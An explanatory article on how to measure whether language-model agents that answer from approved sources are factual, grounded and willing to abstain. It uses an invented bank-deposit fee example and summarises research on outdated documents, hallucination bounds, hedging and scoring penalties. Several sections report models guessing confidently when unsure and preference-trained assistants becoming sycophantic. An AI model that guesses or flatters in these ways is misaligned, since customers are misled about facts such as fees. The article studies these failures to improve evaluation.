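# Measuring factuality, grounding and abstention in deployed language-model agents

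## What is being measured when an agent answers from approved sources

A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It works in steps and can call tools such as search, databases or payment systems. Companies use these agents to answer questions from customers and staff. Many restrict the agent to approved sources, which are the current versions of documents the organisation allows it to rely on, such as a bank's terms and conditions or a hospital's treatment guidelines.

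Assessing the reliability of an agent that answers from approved sources means checking whether its statements are true, whether they follow from those sources, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it says so when the sources do not contain the answer. These questions sound similar, but an agent can pass one test and fail another on the same sentence, so a single accuracy figure leaves out much of this information.

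### How the agent produces an answer

A language model's knowledge is fixed when its training ends, and it rarely includes an organisation's internal files. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the name for a system that combined the memory in a model's parameters with an external memory of text.

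Before anyone asks a question, the organisation cuts its documents into passages and builds an index of them. When a question arrives, the system may reword it or split it into parts. A retriever then searches the index, either for passages that share words with the question or for passages whose numerical representations are close to the question's, and returns the best few. The model reads these and writes an answer, usually with citations. It may instead call another tool, such as one that carries out a withdrawal, or decline to answer.

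All this can run as a fixed pipeline, in which the designer sets the order of the steps in advance. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguish this from an agent, in which the model chooses as it goes whether to search, what to search for and how often. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) prints the instructions for one agent. The agent has a search tool that returns the five most relevant sentences of each passage and a reading tool that returns the whole passage. It must search, read, evaluate and repeat. After a poor search it may reword the query, add a distinguishing detail, break the question down, or "stop searching and answer from what you have", but these options don't include declining to answer. Reading the whole passage also matters, because the five sentences may well include a fee but leave out the sentence that limits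 it to certain customers.

### A bank deposit as the running example

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant whether they can withdraw their fixed-term deposit early without a fee. (A fixed-term deposit pays an agreed rate of interest on money that the customer commits to leaving in the account for a set period, such as a year.) The bank's current policy, which took effect on 1 March 2026, sets a $40 fee for deposits opened on or after that date and doesn't cover older ones. The previous version made early withdrawal free. It no longer applies to anyone, but a copy is still in the index. The bank now charges $15 for early withdrawal of older deposits, but that figure is in an internal memo that nobody has added to the approved sources.

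The bank is invented, but its policy is ordinary. According to Newcastle Permanent's *Can I access my funds before my Term Deposit matures?* page, customers who opened or renewed a deposit from 23 February 2026 must give 31 days' notice to withdraw early and accept an interest adjustment. Earlier deposits require no notice, but the rate on the amount withdrawn early drops to 0.01% a year. ME Bank's *Ending your term deposit early* has a similar dividing line at 29 May 2016, but a deposit that started before that date and has since rolled over falls under the newer rule. The opening date therefore does not always determine which rule applies.

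An agent can also answer from a superseded version of a source. A notice from MyState Bank (2025) replaced a clause under which money withdrawn early earned no interest. From 1 September 2025 a sliding scale applies, and in the bank's worked example a customer who withdraws halfway through a 4.00% deposit still earns 1.60%. An agent that reads the old clause would tell that customer to expect no interest.

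Finding the right page among many similar ones is hard. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from IBM, includes a collection of 4,497 banking documents. Retrieval put about 32% of the relevant banking passages in the top five results, compared with an average of 52% for the four collections outside banking and telecoms. The researchers suspect that the banking result was lower because the documents are long and heavily linked, and because competing companies have nearly identical product pages.

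### Truth and support come apart

A statement is factual if it is true, and grounded if it follows from the sources the agent was given, even if those sources are wrong. The bank example includes an answer of each kind.

| Kind of case | Deposit opened | The agent's answer | True? | Follows from the current policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | May 2026 | "Early withdrawal costs $40." | Yes | Yes |
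| True but unsupported | June 2024 | "Early withdrawal costs $15." | Yes | No, the policy is silent |
| Supported by the wrong version, and false | May 2026 | "Early withdrawal is free." | No | No, only from the superseded version |
| Partly answerable | One in May 2026, one in June 2024 | "$40 for the newer deposit. The policy does not cover the older one; please ask a branch." | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes |
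| Unanswerable | June 2024 | "The policy does not cover deposits opened before March 2026; please ask a branch." | Makes no claim about the fee | Nothing to follow from, so the agent declines |

People find the $15 answer the hardest to count as an error because the customer gets the right figure. But nothing the bank had approved supported that answer, and whatever produced it (a guess, or another bank's page that the model saw in training) would have produced a wrong figure just as easily.

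*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a fairly exact test for grounding. A statement s passes if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the cited passage and s is read as of a particular time. The test allows some inference. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, even though it never states his age. Before applying the test, an evaluator has to fill in the statement's missing context from the conversation. "Yes, that costs $40", for instance, has to become "withdrawing early from a fixed-term deposit opened in May 2026 costs $40".

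The test deliberately excludes factuality. Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as something to measure separately, so a sentence copied from the bank's old policy passes because that document does say early withdrawal is free. Someone has to check separately whether the policy is current.

That check matters because an outdated document can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. It tested models on questions they had answered correctly unaided, this time showing them a genuine but outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of the answers from Llama and 37% of those from Qwen (two families of openly available models) became wrong. When the prompt told the model to follow the document, the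 figures rose to 66% and 75%. These higher figures are probably the better guide to deployed agents, which are normally told to follow their documents. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a newer model.

A second experiment by Ahmed and colleagues suggests a partial fix. In 50 cases they kept the old document the same and changed only the question's date. The models barely adjusted. Once the prompt stated when the old rule stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama in 47 or 50 depending on the format. A bank that leaves old policies in its index has good reason to write the expiry date into them.

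Retrieval alone will not do this sorting, because it ranks passages by relevance to the question, not by whether the document is still in force. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), an engineer asks whether a software security flaw is still unpatched. The notice announcing the flaw closely matches the question, but the note announcing the fix uses different words and ranks 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents. The bank's old policy has the same advantage as the flaw notice, because it describes early withdrawal without a fee in much the same words as the customer.

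One model can be better than another at factual recall but worse at grounding. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models on long answers that had to follow from a supplied document and, separately, on short factual questions answered from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the first test and 57.1% on the second, while GPT-5 mini scored 58.3% and 16.0%. The tests use different questions and marking, so scores can't be compared between them, but the models' ranking can, and it reverses by a wide margin. A company that chose between these models by their factual recall would have picked the one that scored lower on grounding.

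The word "hallucination" is used for both kinds of failure, and researchers do not agree on its meaning. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "factuality" hallucinations, which contradict the real world, from "faithfulness" hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the supplied text, and concedes that the field's categories overlap. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) want to apply the word to a false statement only if it also conflicts with the model's training data or its input. In their example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that is false, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. They do call it a hallucination if a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model, asked what the document says, replies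 "Paris", even though Paris did host the Games. Most people who run an agent use the word more broadly, for any plausible statement that is false or unsupported. Both examples could count under that definition. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

### Grounds for declining

Abstention is declining to answer or act, or asking for what is missing, because an answer or action would not be justified. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines it more narrowly as refusing to answer a query, but counts a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. Ignoring the question, or answering a different one without saying so, is a failure to follow instructions, not abstention.

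The survey groups the reasons for declining to answer by whether they come from the query, the model or human values. An agent may decline because the query is ambiguous or incomplete ("What causes the symptoms?"), because nobody could know the answer, or because the supplied text does not contain it. The last reason applies to the customer with the 2024 deposit. If a customer doesn't say when the deposit began, the question is incomplete and the agent should ask for the date.

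The model is the reason to abstain when the question is sound and the evidence is available, but this particular system will probably get the answer wrong. For example, MyState's sliding scale is clear, but an agent that is bad at arithmetic might do better to hand over a customer who has made two partial withdrawals at different points in the term.

Wen and colleagues score each ground from 0 to 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. If any score is 0, the system declines. If all are 1, it answers. Otherwise, it abstains in part, by a rule the survey leaves to the designer. The customer with two deposits is one of these middle cases, and the right reply answers in part and declines in part.

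Human values cover requests that would compromise safety, privacy or fairness, such as a question about how to empty a relative's deposit without the relative noticing. Refusing these differs from abstaining for lack of evidence. An agent that rightly says "the policy does not say" could answer if it had more evidence, but it should refuse to help empty the deposit even if the bank's documents fully explain the withdrawal procedure. A test that pools the two can make an agent look careful about evidence when it is only strict about harm. However, in experiments on two small models, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* that the internal signals for the three grounds are partly separate and partly shared.

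Test sets for document-based agents mostly concern the query. *MTRAG* (2025) labels each question as answerable, partially answerable or unanswerable from its documents. Its successor, MTRAG-UN, adds underspecified questions. Rosenthal and colleagues found that models consistently handled these badly, tending to pick a plausible reading and answer that. They also sensibly require a request for clarification to ask for the missing information, so a reply that only says the agent cannot answer without the user's location does not count. Wen and colleagues describe abstention as a step towards getting more information, by asking the user or searching again.

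### The table of outcomes

Evidence sufficiency is whether the material available to the agent contains enough information to answer the question. Combining this with what the agent did gives six possible outcomes.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence sufficient** | No error, provided the answer also follows from the source | Evidence error: the agent misread, ignored or overrode the source | Over-abstention |
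| **Evidence insufficient** | Unsupported answer, right by luck or from memory | Hallucination, where the agent should have declined | No error: justified abstention |

The survey's version of this table has only five cells. Where the agent should have abstained, Wen and colleagues include cells for abstaining and for being wrong, but none for a correct answer. Such answers are common. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading models of that time answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the supplied text was insufficient. Many correct answers remained after the researchers removed questions that the model could answer with no text at all. The $15 reply belongs in the missing cell, and a test without that cell will miscount it. How to score the reply is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the law that governs the advice.

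Joren and colleagues define a text as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, even an incorrect one. This definition is practical because testers can apply it without knowing the true answer. But it also counts the bank's superseded policy as sufficient when that is the only text the agent has. To catch the error when the agent tells a customer that withdrawal is free, the tester has to judge sufficiency against the current versions only.

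Sometimes the search fails to retrieve a relevant policy that is in the index. A model that then declines to answer has behaved properly given the passages it received, but the customer still does not get an answer that the bank's documents contain. Testers can detect this by recording whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question, and separately whether the whole approved collection was. If only the whole collection was sufficient, the search failed, and tuning the model to answer more readily would be the wrong fix.

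Even the top left cell can overstate how much the agent relies on the documents. Tang and colleagues point out that a correct answer with an accurate citation may come from a model that already knew the answer and merely found a source for it. To credit the documents, one has to show that the model could not answer without them and that they changed what it said. The bank can test this easily by removing the policy and asking about the fee, then putting back a copy in which the fee is $55 and asking again.

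## Why fluent and confident wording says little about accuracy

When an agent answers a question that its approved sources do not settle, it relies on whatever the model picked up in training, and the answer usually reads as smoothly as one taken from those sources. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude said it was an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context.

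### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which lets it assign a probability to any whole text. Kalai and colleagues proved that such a model can be expected to produce falsehoods even if everything in its training text was true. Their proof compares generating statements with sorting them into valid ones and errors. Any model that can generate statements can also sort them, and if it sorts them badly, it must generate them badly too.

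The proof starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones (V) and errors (E). The sorting test draws half its examples from the same kind of text as the training data, which is all valid, and half at random from the errors. To sort with a language model, accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. Then, for any model,

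error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The factor of two arises because the test gives each half of its examples half the total weight. An error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test. If the sorter wrongly accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. Valid statements that the sorter wrongly rejects lie in the model's low-probability region. A calibrated model generates statements from that region about as often as they occur in real text, which is twice the weight of the rejected valid statements in the test. Only a small part of what it generates there can be valid, because valid statements are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest is false.

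The bound is informative only when both subtracted terms are small. The first is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so the term subtracts about half a percentage point. For a yes-or-no question it subtracts at least 100 points, which makes the bound uninformative. The second term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output lands above the threshold and how often real text does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

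A model can learn to classify spellings well because they follow patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific result using the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how likely the next item is to be new. If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people who don't appear in the model's training text. The model can only guess at those answers, so one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts.

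The exact statement has some slack. With probability of at least 99%, and N training examples,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19% for a billion training examples but less than 8% for a million. The result holds for any learning algorithm, but it assumes that each fact has only one wording and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where those assumptions fail, and cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely support the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

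Singletons don't explain every error. Country capitals appear often in training text, so the bound is uninformative for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be at fault there, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their clearest example of a poor model is the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model made the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

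None of this sets a minimum error rate for a finished product. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement. Suppose such replies make up 5% of the training text on some subject. The model gives them 100% of the time, so the difference, δ, is 0.95, which cancels the rest of the bound. Later training deliberately moves a model partway toward this behavior, which makes it less calibrated in this sense. This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities of whole texts, so a product may lose it and still report its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of guessing largely to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

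A bank's agent can also read the $40 fee in the policy it is given, so it does not have to recall it. The bound matters more for the customer with the 2024 deposit, because the $15 fee is in an internal memo that the model almost certainly never saw, so any figure it gives from memory is a guess.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues (2024) define hallucination as any disagreement between a model's output and a computable function that gives the right answers. They prove that for every computable model, there is some such function on which it hallucinates, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* sets out their theorems. Given a list of models, one can build a function whose answer to the first question differs from the first model's, whose answer to the second differs from the second model's,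 and so on, so that every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong. It follows that no computable model can eliminate its own hallucinations.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way.

The paper argues that the difficulty arises when a model combines what it knows into one answer, and that this step cannot have every desirable property.

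The usual reply to Xu and colleagues is that their definition does not allow a model to decline to answer. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts the theorem but notes that a failure becomes a hallucination "when the model still produces an answer". *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) argues that, because a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, what matters is how many inputs a hallucination-free system can be guaranteed to answer correctly. Computability theory still limits that number for some problems.

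The reply seems right for a deployed agent. The function in the theorem is constructed specifically to make every model on the list fail, and a bank's fee schedule is not. A simple program could read the opening date, quote $40 for deposits opened on or after 1 March 2026 and decline for the rest. As long as the policy was correct, it would never misstate the fee. A language model is less predictable than that program, but the theorem gives no error rate for it on such questions. If a supplier advertises a low hallucination rate, buyers should also ask for the system's coverage, which is the share of questions it answers rather than declines.

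### Hedges and changing answers

Guesses would do less harm if readers could recognise them from their wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording reveals guesses in five openly available models, and registered their hypotheses before scoring any replies. They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that left out the subject but had the same correct answer. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters divided the replies between them and coded the wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or any plain statement) or assertive ("definitely").

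| | Complete question | Subject left out |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Selective risk (share of answers that were wrong) | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |

Across both forms, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive. Most were plain statements, as were most correct answers.

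Sadi and colleagues measure how well wording separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of pairs and only the right answer in about 8%. The other 70% are ties. This gives an AUROC of roughly 0.57. The published figure, which uses all three levels of wording, is 0.56.

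Leaving out the subject made errors more common but did not reliably make the wrong answers more hesitantly worded. The difference between 22.3% and 27.3% could easily be chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. A bank customer who asks about "my deposit" without giving its date needs the answer to state what it assumes, for example "$40, assuming you opened it on or after 1 March 2026".

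These numbers probably don't carry over directly to a bank's agent. The models answered from memory, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. None of the models was proprietary. The raters had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so Sadi and colleagues moved 247 replies into the abstention category before the final analysis. The raters had agreed closely on which answers were correct, so measuring their agreement did not reveal the mistake.

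Asking the same question on different days also exposes unreliable answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They judged factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over time and across different phrasings.

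Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also made errors by leaving out caveats, presenting outdated information as current and giving the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

If an agent gives two contradictory answers and the facts have not changed, at least one is false, however confident it sounds. A customer who asks only once cannot see the contradiction. A bank can check for contradictions by repeating its test questions over several days, but consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, an agent that retrieves an outdated policy every time will consistently tell customers that withdrawal is free when it no longer is.

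### What confident wording does to readers

Readers respond to how certain a system appears. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. They were also more confident when its advice was correct, but certainty accounted for about 12% of the relevant variation and correctness for only about 3%. The shifts were small, at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty made no difference to confidence.

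Other experiments measured what people do with advice (reliance) rather than how much they trust it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews controlled studies in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving the decisions they made with it. Citations could raise trust even when they gave weak support. Access to the sources may help people spot wrong answers, which is a reason to link to the exact clause rather than add a footnote that only looks official.

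Researchers disagree about whether expressing uncertainty helps. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and accuracy on the task. Much may depend on how reliable the hedges are. A reader who ignored every hedged answer in the study by Sadi and colleagues would discard about one answer in six but reduce the error rate only from 44% to 40%. Hedges would be far more useful if they fell mostly on wrong answers.

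Even a well-placed warning may not help if the reader has no better way to find the answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* uses this to explain why displaying the AI's confidence failed to improve decisions in one study, where people struggled with the same cases as the AI. A bank customer also has no better way to find out the fee, so a doubtful answer about it should include a phone number for someone who can confirm it.

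The effect of an uncertainty warning also depends on which part of the answer it marks. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Word-level marking made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

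People do notice tone when asked about it. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people try to draw out hallucinations with their own prompts and then rate the replies from −1 to +1. The average ratings were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for ease of verifying sources, and only 0.09 for freedom from deceptive presentation. These ratings are opinions, since nobody checked the replies, and people told to look for hallucinations are more suspicious than a hurried customer.

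### Preference training and the confident tone

After pretraining, many chatbots are also trained on readers' preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If the people choosing cannot check a fact, a polished reply has an advantage whether or not it is true.

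*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this process rewards confidence and penalises restraint, because raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong reply to a hedged, accurate one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says common errors in preference data include preferring fluent wrong answers and finding longer answers more helpful. Length is a poor guide. In a separate part of their study, Sadi and colleagues found that the models wrote about 45% more when users said they were patients or physicians.

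The case against preference training rests more on how the method works than on experiments that vary tone alone. The evidence is firmer for a related effect, sycophancy, which is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Müller and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who documented it in five deployed assistants, and note that human raters prefer replies that agree with them. A bank that tunes its agent on customers' thumbs-up ratings risks making it sycophantic. Before seeing the charge, the customer with the 2024 deposit would probably rate "Early withdrawal is free" above "The policy does not cover your deposit".

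## Scoring answers when the system may say it does not know

Customers' ratings can train a model to guess, and so can tests. Developers choose between models by their test scores, and most tests measure plain accuracy, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A system that maximises accuracy therefore never declines to answer.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

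The approved policy does not list the fee for the customer with the 2024 deposit. If the agent has ten equally plausible fees to choose from, picking one has an expected score of 0.1, while declining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best reply under this kind of scoring. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has some chance of earning the point, and declining has none.

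Their example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. On accuracy, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini.

In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues reviewed the ten benchmarks behind four popular leaderboards and found that nine give practically no credit for admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench, for instance, asks a model to repair real software and gives a wrong repair the same score as an admission that the model could not fix the problem. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. An admission of uncertainty may still score lower than a guess there, because a reply that doesn't help the user solve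 the problem earns 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors or hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this cannot replace a count of hallucinations, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error. They also doubt that another specialist hallucination test would help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

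### What a penalty for errors changes

The classic remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn one point, abstention nothing, and a wrong answer cost L points. If the agent's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays only if

p > t = L/(1 + L)

L is the error penalty and t is the confidence threshold. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the score is plain accuracy. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The penalty for a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t), so a bank that wants answers only above 95% confidence needs a penalty of 19.

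A tester can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention, giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. (Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns these back into 1, 0 and −L.) Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

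Declining usually costs something too, since the customer leaves without an answer. If it costs a points, answering only has to beat −a, and the threshold becomes

t = (L − a)/(1 + L)

Suppose a right answer about a fee saves the bank a $4 phone call, and a wrong one costs it $36 in refunds and staff time. A wrong answer then loses 9 times what a right one gains, so L is 9 and the threshold is 90%. A customer asks about "my deposit" without saying when it began, and 87% of the bank's deposits began on or after 1 March 2026. An agent that assumes the newer terms and quotes $40 will be right 87% of the time. Its expected score is 0.87 − 0.13 × 9 = −0.30, so it should not answer.

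If sending people to the phone annoys them enough to cost the bank another $2 each time, a becomes 0.5 and the threshold drops to 85%. Quoting $40 is then better than declining, because it scores −0.30 on average rather than −0.50. Asking for the date is better than either. In 87% of cases it leads to a correct answer of $40, and in the rest the agent declines and loses half a point. After subtracting a tenth of a point for the extra message, asking is worth about 0.7 points. Setting a to −0.7 in the formula raises the threshold for answering straight away to 97%.

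A deduction for declining has the largest effect when the penalty for errors is small. With an error penalty of 1 point, deducting half a point for declining lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 25%. If declining loses as many points as an error, the agent should always answer.

For the 2024 deposit, p depends on what the bank counts as right. If the bank gives the point for a correct but unsupported "$15", an agent that is 95% sure of the figure should answer. If the bank treats unsupported answers as errors, no figure can earn the point, so p is zero and the agent should decline whenever an error is penalized more heavily than declining.

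A single penalty also treats all errors as equally harmful. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up load limit for a lift. Telling a customer that withdrawal is free when it costs $40 probably does more damage than quoting $45, so a bank might reasonably set a larger penalty for understating a charge than for overstating it.

A small penalty for wrong answers would have reversed the ranking of the two OpenAI models. With a penalty of L per wrong answer, o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L, so GPT-5-mini leads once L exceeds about 0.08. Ranking them by accuracy is therefore right only for someone who considers wrong answers almost harmless. With a penalty of 1, they score −56.2 and −4.8, both below the 0 that a program would score by declining every question.

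### Stating the penalty in the question

Testers have usually applied such penalties without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which give the model the scoring rules along with the question. For a penalty of 1, the rubric lists the points for right and wrong answers and includes an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be right. For plain accuracy, the instruction is to make a best guess.

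With that second instruction, the share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5-mini declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower score on the plain test therefore came from declining more questions. The instruction added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Most of the questions it had been declining were ones it would have answered wrongly.

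In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer who looks only at the score would adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. GPT-4.1 graded the results.

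They then repeated the test at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, stating the scoring in the question. Each table cell gives a model's average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Penalty not stated, scored at L = 0 | Penalty not stated, scored at L = 1 | L = 0 stated | L = 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
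| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under plain accuracy, shown in the first column, the check makes every model look worse, although it removes many errors. The difference between the first two columns is the error rate. With the check, GPT-5's error rate fell from 44% to 14%, while its share of right answers fell by seven percentage points. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of a point. For Gemini 3 Pro, the break-even penalty is about half a point.

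With the scoring stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the check, because the models were told never to abstain and the researchers used a different prompt, which picked the better of the two answers. The second column also shows that a penalty of 1 was enough to favour the check even when it was not stated. The stronger argument for stating the penalty is that it changes what the model does. Without the check, telling Grok 4 about a penalty of 1 raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22, and telling GPT-5 raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18.

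The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Kalai and colleagues do not present this experiment as a fair comparison of the models, since they used default settings and did not equalise cost. It covers only one method, on one set of questions that a model answers from memory. The experiment shows which choice the scores would favour, but not whether developers would make that choice or whether models trained against such scores would hallucinate less in use.

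### Whether a stated penalty carries over to use

People rarely attach a scoring rule to a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a scoring rule are closer to ordinary use in that respect. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be without being told, though someone would first have to decide how serious each error is.

This objection is weaker for a company's own agent than for a public chatbot. The bank writes the standing instructions that accompany every customer's question, and it can state the penalty there. But given the results at penalties of 3 and 9, a bank that tells its agent it will lose nine points for an error should not assume that the agent will answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

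The bank also has to test the agent with the instructions it uses in deployment. One sentence in the instructions moved GPT-5-mini from answering about a third of the questions to answering nearly all of them, so a score under one wording may be a poor guide to performance under another. The bank could run the same questions under its real instructions, with and without the penalty, and compare coverage and selective risk. If the agent is careful only with the penalty, the live instructions have to include it.

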